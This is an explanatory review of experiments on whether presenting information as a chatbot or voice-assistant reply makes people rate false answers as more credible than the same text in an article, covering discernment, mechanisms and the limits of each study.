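# Does the dialogue format itself make people trust AI answers more than they should?

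## What it means for a format to inflate trust

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions. Chatbots and voice assistants built on LLMs now handle many questions that people used to type into a search engine, including questions about symptoms and medicines. They reply in conversation, addressing the user directly, answering the particular question and letting the user ask another. They also make mistakes, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as correct ones. Psychologists and communication researchers have therefore asked whether the conversational form itself makes people believe an answer more readily than they would believe the same words on a page.

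In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) used the claim that 80% of patients with hypertension (high blood pressure) need no drug treatment, which a fact-checking service had marked as false. A patient who believes it may stop taking medication they need. Suppose one group of readers sees the claim in an online article and rates its credibility 2 out of 5, while another group sees the same sentences as ChatGPT's reply to a user and rates their credibility 3.

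That gap is suggestive, but it settles little unless we know whether readers were randomly assigned to a version, whether the two screens differed in anything besides the chat format, and how readers rated a correct answer in the same two forms. If the chat also raised the correct answer's rating by a point, it made readers more generous overall, but if it didn't raise that rating at all, it made them worse at spotting the error.

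### Credibility, trust and reliance

The 2 and the 3 are credibility ratings, which are judgements of how accurate or believable one answer is. Trust is a person's self-reported willingness to depend on the source, and reliance is what the person then does. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, as when a patient reads the false claim and stops taking the tablets, while underreliance means rejecting a correct answer, such as one about why the tablets matter.

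In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues measured the credibility of information separately from the trustworthiness of its source, dividing trustworthiness into expertise, goodwill and integrity. They argue that the distinction matters most in health, because people without medical knowledge find it easier to judge a source than to check its information. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) add the credibility of the medium, meaning the channel that carries a message, regardless of who sent it.

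These judgements can easily differ. In Penn State News' *Q&A* about trust in ChatGPT, the researcher Yongnam Jung described focus groups whose members used ChatGPT to search for information but did not trust the results. However, the participants came mostly from higher education and had heard a lot about the technology's failings. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants named online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source overall, yet gave specific pieces of information higher credibility ratings when they came from a conversational agent. Perhaps people think of news stories about invented facts when asked about chatbots in general, but not when reading a tidy paragraph about appendicitis.

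How much people rely on an answer can differ from how much they believe it. One patient may fully believe a chatbot's reply but still call the pharmacist because a mistake would be serious. Another may only half believe it but act on it because no doctor is available until Monday. Many of these experiments measure credibility ratings, and we can't work out from a half-point rise in a rating how many more people would skip their tablets.

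### Discernment and calibration

Discernment is the mean credibility rating of true answers minus the mean rating of false ones. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A reader who feels 80% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if eight are correct and overconfident if only six are. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, someone who is 99% sure of every true answer and 90% sure of every false one rates the true answers higher but is far too confident in the false ones.

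A single average is not enough to show whether a format inflates trust. In an invented example, a health website gets 60 of every 100 answers right. On a 5-point scale, its readers rate the true answers 4.0 on average and the false ones 2.0, so discernment, the difference between the two, is 2.0. Their overall mean is 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.2. The readers then move to a chatbot and their overall mean rises to 3.8, but quite different changes could produce that figure.

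| | Share of answers that are right | Rating of true answers | Rating of false answers | Discernment | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 60% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Chatbot: ratings rise evenly | 60% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Chatbot: ratings rise for false answers only | 60% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Chatbot: the answers are better | 90% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

In the row where the chatbot's answers are better, readers judge each answer exactly as they did before but see fewer bad ones. If they report more trust in the chatbot, their extra trust is justified, so it isn't inflation. In the other two chatbot rows, the answers are no better than the website's and the extra belief comes from the format alone, so both count as inflation.

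The two rises do different damage, though. Suppose readers act on any answer they rate above 3. After the even rise, the typical false answer sits at 2.6, so readers still don't act on it, although a larger rise would push it above 3. After the rise for false answers only, the typical false answer sits at 3.5 and readers act on it. An even rise might help people who start out too suspicious. Such people are not rare. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted falsehoods. Whether an even rise leaves people trusting more than they should therefore depends on how well calibrated they were to begin with. A rise for false answers alone makes true and false answers harder to tell apart wherever people start.

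Showing the same words with and without the dialogue format rules out better answers from the chatbot as the explanation for a difference in trust. Researchers can detect a rise in trust with true texts alone, but they need false texts to learn whether people also accept more errors. They need both to tell whether the format makes people worse at distinguishing true from false or more trusting of everything.

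### What a chat answer bundles together

"The chat format" refers loosely to the many changes that occur when an article becomes a chatbot's reply. The named source is ChatGPT instead of a publisher. The user asks a question first and may ask another afterward. The text often appears gradually instead of all at once. The tone is more personal, with greetings and "I" and "you". The reply addresses, or seems to address, the user's own question. Its length may differ, and an LLM has written the prose, which tends to be orderly and clear.

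Any of these might change a rating. In *The MAIN Model*, an account of how the features of digital media affect credibility, Sundar (2008) described how a long message can lead people to apply the rule of thumb that length means strength before they weigh its content. Sundar also divided interactivity into parts, including the sense of dialogue, how each message depends on what the user did, and the flow of the exchange, and argued that each may trigger a different mental shortcut. Tailoring can be partly an illusion, because people who ask ChatGPT a specific question tend to think the reply is specific too, when it is often generic, as Sundar pointed out in the Penn State interview.

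To show that one feature of a format inflates trust, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed. Huschens and colleagues separated the effect of the interface from that of the prose. They showed 606 people four short factual texts in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text, and separately varied whether the text came from Wikipedia or ChatGPT. The interface made no detectable difference, and the median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three. Readers found ChatGPT's prose slightly clearer and more engaging and read it faster, but judged it no more competent or trustworthy. If the researchers had shown ChatGPT's prose only in the ChatGPT window, they would have attributed its clarity to the window. The texts contained no major errors and the screens were still images, so the study didn't test how people respond to wrong answers or live conversations.

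Greussing and colleagues tried to isolate the format's effect on trust. They gave 1,059 people in Germany the same accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot or a human scientist. Some saw it all at once, and others watched it unfold as a chat with typing indicators. People found the unfolding version more objective, trustworthy and credible, whichever source it came from. This is about as close as anyone gets to testing the dialogue format separately from the AI. But the static version had structured headings, so layout changed along with timing. And because all the information was accurate, the experiment could not measure how well people told true information from false.

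Some features are hard to separate from a format. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's materials, the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, the forum post had voting controls and a username that hinted at health expertise, and the ChatGPT exchange had no images. They argue that such features are part of what these formats are. Including them is a fair choice for studying how real readers respond, but it makes it harder to tell whether the dialogue itself affects trust, because the lack of a photograph could in principle explain some of any difference.

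### Why a conversation might raise belief

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in what they predict for true and false answers. One is processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read and understand. Plain words, large type and strong contrast all raise it, and Anderl and colleagues summarise research in which people found a message more credible the more easily they took it in. Repetition has a similar effect, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, because a familiar claim is easier to process and seems truer. Since a false sentence can be just as easy to read as a true one, fluency predicts that trust will rise equally for both. It predicts no rise when the article and the chat use the same words in equally legible type, so it explains the appeal of LLM prose better than it explains any effect of dialogue.

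Social presence is the sense of dealing with an intelligent being. Anderl and colleagues measured it by asking people how much they felt they were interacting with one as they read or listened. They cite earlier work in which voices and conversational exchanges strengthened this sense, which was associated with higher credibility. Here too, credibility should rise for true and false answers alike, because a wrong reply can create as much social presence as a right one.

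The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more specific reason to believe a conversational partner. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that talk is normally a cooperative effort in which people expect certain things of each other. One expectation is "Try to make your contribution one that is true", which rules out saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for. Grice also described a driver with a broken-down car, who has some hope that a passer-by will help but forms stronger and more definite expectations once the passer-by joins in under the bonnet. The difference between a page and a chat seems similar, because a chatbot that takes up a user's question looks like someone who has joined in.

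Anderl and colleagues extend Grice's account of human conversation to machines, suggesting that a conversational agent triggers the same habits, including the presumption of truthfulness. If so, the format should increase trust in false answers most, because readers become less likely to look for mistakes, and correct answers would survive scrutiny anyway. But the same expectations can also count against a speaker. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) found that people choosing restaurants reacted more negatively to a missing grade when a conversation left it out than when a Yelp listing did, and were more likely to recall that it was missing. By that logic, readers should miss a chatbot's subtle errors but lose more trust in it after a glaring error than they would in an article.

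Truth-default theory, which the deception researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, holds that people presume others are honest. Levine considers this sensible because most communication is honest most of the time, though it lets an occasional deceiver through. People drop the presumption in some circumstances, for instance when a cue makes them suspect a lie. The theory alone doesn't explain why people would trust a chatbot more than an article, since the presumption applies to both. It would also have to be true that the article prompts suspicion where the chat does not. People would then believe false answers more often in a chat, while their trust in true answers, which give less cause for suspicion in either format, would stay roughly the same. The theory is also an imperfect fit for LLMs because it concerns lies, and the usual trouble with an LLM is error.

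The elaboration likelihood model concerns how much effort people put into judging a message. In Sundar's summary, a reader on the central route evaluates the content, while a reader on the peripheral route goes by surface cues such as an attractive source or the colour of the type. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero think health questions make people rely more on surface cues, because the answer matters a great deal to an anxious patient who cannot easily check it. If a chat reply encourages the same shift, readers will rate good and bad content more alike. Ratings of false answers should rise. Ratings of true answers could rise or fall, since these answers gain from the polish but lose some of the credit that a careful reader would give to a sound argument.

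The last mechanism depends on what people believe about machines. Sundar described a machine heuristic, the belief that a machine is objective and free of ideological bias. In an experiment he recounts, people rated identical news stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had selected them than when they thought news editors had. A later paper, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022), distinguishes a positive machine heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than humans) from a negative one (machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements). In that study, people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive towards machines.

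Either belief is about the source, so it should raise or lower trust in true and false answers together. The effect of a conversational style on these beliefs is less obvious. Sundar expected a humanlike interface to weaken the impression of machine objectivity, which would make factual answers less credible. Greussing and colleagues predicted the same for their unfolding chat but found the opposite. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* offers a possible explanation for a gain. In their experiment, strong conversational cues raised trust in an assistant by suppressing the negative heuristic, the belief that a machine is mechanical and incapable of judgement. The assistant gave out misinformation, so the experiment shows that these cues can increase trust in false answers, but not whether they would do so as much for true ones.

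Ratings alone are rarely enough to show which of these accounts is right. If only false answers gain credibility, fluency and social presence cannot be the whole explanation, but Grice's maxim, the truth default and the peripheral route all remain possible. Researchers often ask participants how fluent or humanlike the source felt, then test statistically whether those feelings account for the difference in credibility. Anderl and colleagues, who did this, warn that it cannot establish a cause, since an unmeasured factor may affect both the feeling and the rating. They suggest changing the suspected cause directly, for example by setting the text in a font that is harder to read, or by reminding readers of an encyclopedia that people wrote it.

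## The same text as an encyclopedia page, a typed chatbot reply and a spoken reply

Anderl and colleagues ran an early and unusually direct test of whether people are more likely to miss errors when information comes in a conversation. In two online experiments in 2023, they presented the same short answers to people in the UK as a Wikipedia page, a typed reply from ChatGPT or a spoken reply from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Half of the answers contained planted errors. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and planned analyses beforehand, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

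The answers covered six general questions: what to do on meeting a wolf, the risks of hookah smoking, how many people died on the Titanic, what appendicitis is, how many bones the human body has, and what Slovenia is like. For the correct versions, the researchers shortened Wikipedia articles and other trustworthy texts. For the faulty versions, they inserted two to four errors into the same text, including wrong facts and contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject. The faulty wolf answer, for example, rightly recommended making loud noises, but as a way to avoid being noticed.

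Each participant saw only one format. For the encyclopedia page, the team edited the code of the real Wikipedia article and took a screenshot. The chat was a screen recording of a user asking ChatGPT the question and the answer appearing bit by bit. For the spoken reply, participants watched a video of a user asking Alexa and Alexa replying aloud. Participants didn't type or speak any questions themselves. After each answer, they rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. The answers that contained errors varied from person to person, so the mistakes were equally hard to spot in every format.

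Experiment 1 had 556 participants and Experiment 2 had 666, after the team removed people who admitted looking up the facts online. About 7% had done so in each experiment, and the share didn't differ detectably between formats. This is the only evidence about behaviour in these experiments, and it doesn't suggest that conversation discourages checking. But with so few checkers, only a large difference would have been detectable.

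The researchers dropped the topics of wolves and bones for Experiment 2. Participants had found the wolf answers less credible than the rest, and in both the chat and voice formats they had rated the faulty answer about bones slightly above the correct one. That left two correct and two faulty answers per person. Half of the participants now saw versions without a brand name.

### Clear evidence for voice, weaker evidence for typed chat

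In both experiments, people rated spoken answers as more credible than the encyclopedia page. They were also worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones when the answers were spoken, so speech must have raised the credibility of faulty answers more than that of correct ones.

These effects are modest. The researchers report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Format explained 11% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 2. Its effect on discernment was smaller, at 3% and 2%. Whether the answer was correct explained 22% and 6%, so correctness affected ratings more than format did, though not by much in Experiment 2.

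The results for typed chat are less consistent. The table gives the p-value for each comparison of discernment. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the formats made no difference. Researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as evidence of a difference.

| Formats compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | p < .001, worse with voice | p = .008, worse with voice |
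| Voice and typed chat | p = .02, worse with voice | p = .665, no clear difference |
| Typed chat and encyclopedia page | p = .212, no clear difference | p = .029, worse with chat |

Anderl and colleagues write in their abstract that people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with "both types of conversational agents". For typed chat, only one of their two experiments found this. The results don't contradict each other, since a small real effect tested on about 200 people per format will often be significant in one experiment and not in another. The researchers had also predicted the second result, based on hints in the first experiment. Combining the two p-values by Stouffer's method gives roughly .015, assuming that both differences were in the same direction. This is reasonable support for a small effect, but it rests on a handful of topics, and abstracts often express more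 certainty than such evidence supports.

There is better evidence that typed chat makes people more believing in general. The smallest difference in credibility between any two formats in Experiment 1 was 0.31 standard deviations, between voice and typed chat, as the researchers calculated when planning Experiment 2. The gap between typed chat and the encyclopedia page must have been larger. So typed chat raised belief in Experiment 1 without detectably weakening people's ability to tell true answers from false ones, and the rise seems to have been similar for both. It also made errors harder to spot, but only in Experiment 2.

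These gaps are hard to interpret in scale points because the article describes the credibility scale as seven-point in one place and five-point in another. The effect sizes and p-values are the same either way. Ratings on the three items were also only loosely consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency, was 0.63, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). Noisy ratings tend to hide real differences, so the study may have underestimated the effect of typed chat.

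### Brand names and general reputation

Experiment 2, which included unbranded versions, suggests that the results did not simply reflect opinions about ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, such as a suspicion of Wikipedia learned from teachers. Removing the names did not significantly change the overall ratings (p = .973) or the effect of format on discernment (p = .855). However, the unbranded page still looked like an encyclopedia entry, so the experiment did not test whether people's expectations of encyclopedias in general affected the results.

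Participants trusted online encyclopedias more in general, so reputation would have favored the encyclopedia page, yet they found the agents' particular answers more credible. No participant rated the same answer in two formats, so no individual gave contradictory ratings. But a survey question about general trust in chatbots would have predicted the opposite of how people rated actual answers.

### What the mediation analysis adds

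After the last answer, Anderl and colleagues asked participants how the experience had felt. The table shows average ratings on 7-point scales.

| | Encyclopedia page | Typed chat | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence, Experiment 1 | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Social presence, Experiment 2 | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Processing fluency, Experiment 1 | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Processing fluency, Experiment 2 | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
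| Enjoyment, Experiment 1 | 5.24 | 4.96 | 4.60 |
| Enjoyment, Experiment 2 | 4.53 | 4.99 | 4.32 |

Social presence was higher with both agents than with the encyclopedia page. Participants found neither agent easier to follow than the page, and they found the voice agent harder, so the agents can't have gained credibility by being easier to process. Participants also didn't report putting in less mental effort with the agents. This is weak evidence against the idea that conversation makes people lazy, because self-reports are a crude measure of effort.

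The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much a format changes a feeling and how strongly that feeling goes along with higher credibility ratings. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the format's effect that might come through the feeling. The path through social presence was positive, since people felt more of it with the agents, and those who felt more of it rated the answers as more credible. The path through fluency was negative, since the agents together were less fluent than the page and people found fluent answers more credible. The two paths worked against each other, and the remaining difference between the agents and the page was about as large as before, so on balance these feelings didn't account for why people believed the agents more.

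This analysis has other weaknesses besides the fact that nobody manipulated the feelings. Participants reported them after rating all the answers, and someone who has just called several answers believable may be more inclined to call their source intelligent. The main comparison also combines typed chat and voice, although their fluency differed. The more worrying result concerns discernment, but the model predicts credibility, so it can't explain why people missed the contradiction about the wolf.

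### Why a picture of ChatGPT had no such effect

Huschens and colleagues, who found that people trusted a text no more when it appeared in a ChatGPT window, ran their survey in July 2023, between the two experiments just described. Their texts covered the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Ratings of competence (p = .998) and trustworthiness (p = .853) were nearly the same across the three interfaces, as were reading times and comprehension scores. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so chance doesn't easily explain the lack of a difference.

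Anderl and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's conversational side was less noticeable in that study. This seems right but incomplete. Participants saw still images, and for the AI-written versions the researchers had asked ChatGPT for "a dictionary article", so even its own prose was in the style of a reference work. But the answers in Anderl and colleagues' videos were also condensed encyclopedia text. Their videos differed in showing a user ask a question and the answer appear gradually.

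Another possible explanation is that Huschens and colleagues' texts had no major errors and scored above 4 out of 5 for competence and trustworthiness in every window. If a conversation mainly keeps readers from marking down faulty answers, it would have had little effect on these texts. The high scores also left little room for ratings to rise.

The sunscreen experiment by Greussing and colleagues helps to choose between these explanations because its text was also correct. Average credibility was 4.94 out of 7 when the text appeared all at once and 5.37 when it unfolded as a chat, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Trustworthiness rose from 5.18 to 5.54. So presenting text as a chat can make it more credible even when it contains no errors for readers to miss, provided that they watch the chat unfold.

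If this reading is right, some of the apparent effect of conversing with an AI comes from watching text arrive, whoever sends it. People following a reply as it appears can't skim ahead or compare the last sentence with the first until the end, and may take the speed of the reply as a sign of honesty, as Greussing and colleagues propose. A chatbot that displayed its whole answer at once might then lose part of its advantage. A study could test this by showing the same faulty answers in the same chat window, typed out for some people and complete from the start for others, but none of these three teams did so.

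All of this evidence comes from the first years of chatbots. In Huschens and colleagues' sample, 29% had never used an LLM application or didn't know of any. People who have since used one every day and noticed a few of its mistakes may react differently to a reply that appears on screen as if it were being typed.

### Is a spoken answer more believable?

Gaiser and Utz had already found, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, that participants considered spoken answers more credible than written ones. In two experiments with 399 and 398 people, they compared a search-engine result with the same text read out by a smart speaker. They invented a service called Yoursearch so that no participant could have an opinion about it. Some answers contained bad advice, such as feeding the wolf, and some named a reputable source, a dubious one or none. Errors and missing sources reduced an answer's credibility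 less when people heard it than when they read it, especially if they cared little about the topic.

Utz offers two reasons. One is that people presume that others are truthful in conversation, which keeps them from asking for sources. The other is that people can't go back over speech to look for inconsistencies as they can with text. The second reason has nothing to do with dialogue, since it would apply equally to a radio bulletin.

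Hearing a reply can make it seem more accurate even when people can also reread it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the US clicked through 20 ready-made questions to what looked like an LLM. Half of the groups only read the replies, while the others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the replies as more accurate (p < .001). The effect was weaker than average for questions about medicines and stronger for general health questions. Listeners didn't consider the system more trustworthy overall or the information less risky to rely on, and they were just as likely to say they would check it elsewhere. The experiment didn't vary whether the replies were correct, so it can't show whether the voice made errors harder to catch.

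In a small Dutch study, by contrast, participants trusted information most when it came as text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trust by Interface*, connected GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Sixteen people from the researchers' own institute used all three, in varying order, to look up topics such as the symptoms of eating disorders or treatments for dry eyes. Unlike participants in the other experiments, they held real conversations and could ask follow-up questions.

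The statistics support less than that. Trust was significantly higher for text than for the robot (p = .024), but it did not differ detectably between text and the ordinary speaker (p = .628), the comparison that matters here. Even the robot result is fragile, because it would miss the threshold of about .017 set by a standard correction for three comparisons. With 16 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. It also included no article or other static text, so it compares voice with text within a conversation but doesn't test the effect of the dialogue format itself.

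The interviews with participants are more useful. Many were used to looking up health information in writing. Several found that GPT-4's numbered lists worked well on a screen but were tiring to listen to. The trust questionnaire included readability, so answers that sounded awkward when read aloud would have lowered the score even if people believed them. Participants also liked being able to look back. One said of the text version, "I can see everything", and explained that this helped in choosing what to ask next.

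Rereading may explain both sets of results. Someone who can reread a faulty answer will find the contradiction and trust the answer less, as happened with the encyclopedia page in Anderl and colleagues' experiments, where half of the answers were faulty. But if the answer is sound, rereading it turns up nothing wrong and may increase trust. If most of GPT-4's replies to these common health questions were sound, people had good reason to prefer them in writing. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were correct.

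## False health claims as an article, a ChatGPT exchange and a forum post

Huschens and colleagues found that a still picture of a ChatGPT window did not affect trust, but their texts contained no major errors. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images, and half of their texts were false. Their participants found the false texts more credible as a ChatGPT exchange than as an online article, but rated the true texts about the same in both formats. So people can become more accepting of an error without watching the reply appear bit by bit.

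The study, published in November 2026, had 405 participants in Poland. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read four texts in one of three formats: an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a discussion forum post. They kept the length, structure and content as similar as they could across formats. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible), where 3 was neutral. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that participants would find the texts more credible overall in the ChatGPT format than in the article format, and that this difference would be larger for false texts. They included the forum because it is also conversational, but between people rather than with an AI.

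### The four claims

The true claims were that soaking the feet in warm water helps reduce a fever, and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. One false claim was that urine therapy (drinking one's own urine or applying it to the body) is good for health. The fact-checking site Science Feedback warns that urine isn't sterile and could cause an infection. The other false claim was that 80% of patients with hypertension need no drug treatment. The researchers took all four verdicts from First Check, a health fact-checking service.

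Two of the claims are less clear-cut than these labels suggest. In The Week's *Is paracetamol the right first-aid for fever?* (2025), First Check relied on a study of 60 patients and endorsed foot soaking only alongside standard treatment. Another fact-checker, THIP Media, rated the bolder claim that soaking can replace fever medicine as false in *Can soaking your legs in hot water help reduce a fever?*, and described soaking as a comfort measure.

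The hypertension claim exaggerates a real condition, white coat hypertension, in which a person's blood pressure is high at the clinic but normal at home. A popular YouTube video claimed that nearly 80% of patients on blood pressure medication have only this condition. A doctor quoted in The Week's *Are 80% of high blood pressure patients just experiencing 'white coat syndrome'?* (2025) said that no study had found such a figure.

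A careful reader might therefore give the foot-soaking text a 3 and the hypertension text a 2, so a middling rating isn't always a mistake. This ambiguity makes the absolute level of discernment hard to interpret, but it affects comparisons between formats less because every group read the same four claims.

### Higher ratings for false claims only

The table gives the average ratings, with discernment worked out from them.

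| | True claims | False claims | Discernment | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| ChatGPT exchange | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 | 3.02 |

Discernment was about half as large with ChatGPT as with the article, and smaller still with the forum post. Almost all of the change came from the false claims, which were rated nearly half a standard deviation higher with ChatGPT than with the article, and about three quarters of a standard deviation higher with the forum post. Format explained 9% of the variation in ratings of the false claims (p < .001) and less than 1% for the true claims (p = .514).

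The ChatGPT format's overall mean credibility was 0.15 higher than the article's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .199), so the predicted overall rise was not supported. But that average combines a rise of 0.39 for false claims with a dip of 0.08 for true ones, so someone who looked only at overall credibility would have concluded that the ChatGPT format was harmless.

If a conversation makes readers less inclined to look for faults, the elaboration likelihood model and truth-default theory would predict a rise in trust for false claims only.

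Another possible explanation is that people were less willing to commit themselves. Their ratings would then have drifted towards 3 from both sides, and the true claims, which started just above 3, could barely fall. The ChatGPT averages fit this explanation, because both are about half as far from 3 as the article's. But the ratings should then also have bunched together, and they did not. The standard deviation for false claims was 0.86 with ChatGPT and 0.85 with the article, which looks more like a real shift towards belief. A better test would use true claims that readers normally rate around 4, since reluctance to commit would lower those ratings.

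In every format, participants on average rated the false claims below the midpoint and below the true ones, but a group with an average of 2.56 can still include many people who believed them. If each person's average rating of the two false claims roughly followed a bell curve, about 10% of people in the article group were above the midpoint, compared with about 20% in the ChatGPT group and 30% in the forum group. These are estimates from the published means and standard deviations.

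### Why the forum did best

Participants found false claims more credible in the forum than in the ChatGPT exchange (p = .032), so the problem isn't specific to AI. Discernment was also lower in the forum, but this is less certain because the difference of 0.16 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.12. These results don't suggest that people who switch from a health forum to ChatGPT become easier to mislead, and they might become slightly harder to mislead. The comparison matters because many people trust forums. In Research!America's *How trustworthy are the following sources of medical and health information?*, 61% of respondents in 2026 called online medical forums very or somewhat trustworthy.

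ChatGPT may have scored lower partly because of its name. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked for advice about cholesterol or chest pain, and varied who appeared to answer. Credibility averaged 3.53 out of 5 when the answer came from a human nurse and 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT. Since everyone read a conversation, the format can't explain that gap. In the Polish study, the conversation may have raised belief while the AI label reduced it. The evidence for this is indirect because Landrum and colleagues used accurate advice and compared ChatGPT with a licensed professional, not with a stranger on a forum.

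The forum post also carried a username that hinted at health expertise, and such hints can matter more than layout. In *The Effects of Website Traits and Medical Skepticism* (2022), Claggett, Kitchens and colleagues gave 2,305 US internet users the same recommendation to try magnesium for leg cramps. They varied whether it appeared as an article or a forum discussion, and whether it was attributed to a physician or a patient. On a scale from 0 to 4, people were 0.18 points more willing to follow the advice when it came from a physician. Their willingness differed by only 0.02 points between the article and the forum (p = .60).

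On this evidence, the username could account for much of the forum's lead. But an expert's name should make true claims more credible too, and the Polish participants rated true claims almost the same in the forum as in the article. The username would explain the result only if people relied on credentials mainly when a claim sounds wrong. That is plausible for urine therapy, but nobody tested it here.

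The average in Claggett and colleagues' experiment also combines two opposite preferences. The people least sceptical of conventional medicine were more willing to follow the advice from a forum, and the most sceptical were more willing to follow it from an article. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's participants were mostly young women, many of them students. If most of them were not very sceptical of conventional medicine, the forum may have done better than it would have with a more mixed group.

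Readers may also see themselves in the people who post on forums. For *Health Information, Credibility, Homophily, and Influence via the Internet* (2008), Wang, Walther and colleagues showed 97 adults, about half recruited from cancer newsgroups, either a mock health website or a discussion post. In both groups, people who felt more similar to the source tended to find it more credible and were more likely to adopt its advice. A chatbot can hardly pass for a fellow patient, so it would be at a disadvantage against a forum regardless of its conversational style.

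### Does chat raise belief, or does an article lower it?

The forum post and the ChatGPT exchange are both conversational, but they are also both something other than an article. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that the article format may prompt people to think more carefully. If so, the chat format merely lacks something that helps readers spot errors, and doesn't inflate trust. Testing the same claims in plain text would have shown whether chat raises belief or the article lowers it. If chat raises belief, readers would rate the false claims about as low in plain text as in the article. If the article lowers it, they would rate them about as high as in the chat.

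The result is the same for someone who moves from health websites to a chatbot, but not for a designer, because the remedy might be to give chat answers whatever makes people read articles critically, rather than to make the chatbot less chatty.

The article was also the only format with a photograph, but this probably didn't lower its ratings. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which a related picture made statements seem slightly truer, by about 0.23 standard deviations on average. In the paper's own experiments, pictures made no difference. If the photograph had any effect on the false articles, it most likely made them more credible and so narrowed the gap with ChatGPT. Nothing in those experiments suggests that a stock photo makes a page look like clickbait, though it might.

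### Experience with chatbots

In the ChatGPT group, people who used LLMs more often rated the texts about as credible as people who used them less. The correlation between use and credibility was 0.01 overall (p = .928) and −0.06 for false claims (p = .485), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero conclude that experience with the technology does not protect people from false content.

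This conclusion is too strong. With 146 people, the data are compatible with a correlation for false claims anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.10, so modest protection remains possible. People who said they knew more about LLMs rated false claims slightly lower (a correlation of −0.14), though that could be chance (p = .103).

The analysis also left out the article and forum groups. To learn whether experience makes people less susceptible to the chat format, the researchers would have to check whether the gap between the article and ChatGPT groups is smaller among frequent users. Frequent users might be more gullible about health claims in general but less swayed by the chat format, and these tendencies would cancel out in a correlation taken from the ChatGPT group alone.

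### Four texts and an unusual sample

The study's most serious weakness is that it used only two true and two false texts. The small p-values show that the result would probably hold for similar people reading the same texts, but they provide little evidence about other health claims. If the effect came mostly from the hypertension text, which sounds reasonable and is partly true, it might not extend to cruder falsehoods.

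The choice of texts may also explain why participants gave the true ones only lukewarm ratings. Landrum and colleagues found that accurate advice scored 3.12 for credibility when it went against common expectations and 3.46 when it matched them. Many people take vitamin C to ward off colds, so a text denying that it works is at a similar disadvantage. The Polish participants were also less familiar with the false claims than the true ones, and they gave unfamiliar claims somewhat lower ratings. Some of their apparent skill at spotting falsehoods may have been wariness of unfamiliar claims, which wouldn't help them recognize a popular myth.

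The other weaknesses affect the size of the effect more than its existence. A single credibility question is a noisy measure, but noise usually hides differences rather than creating them. The sample was 80% female, with an average age of 28.6. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within this group, but an older person who has just learned that they have high blood pressure may react differently. Participants also saw only a screenshot and didn't chat themselves. They therefore had no tailored answers or follow-up questions, which might make a real chatbot more persuasive, and no chance to challenge a doubtful answer.

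The researchers also removed 49 people who misidentified the format when asked about it at the end. This is a reasonable attention check, but it left only people who had noticed what they were reading, and such readers may be unusual outside a laboratory. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an online experiment with 828 people reading about nutrition, found that readers often overlook where a text comes from, and that the source rarely changes their opinion when they do notice it. If the format's effect depends partly on people recognizing what kind of source they are reading, it could be smaller than 0.39 points for readers who skim.

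## A health chatbot that gives false answers in a more or a less conversational style

The Polish experiment compared a chat with an article, so it can't show which parts of a chat make false claims more believable. Liao and Sundar compared two chats, one more conversational than the other, and had people use the assistant rather than look at a picture of it.

The participants were 477 US adults who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person picked one question from a list to send to the assistant and received an answer containing false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

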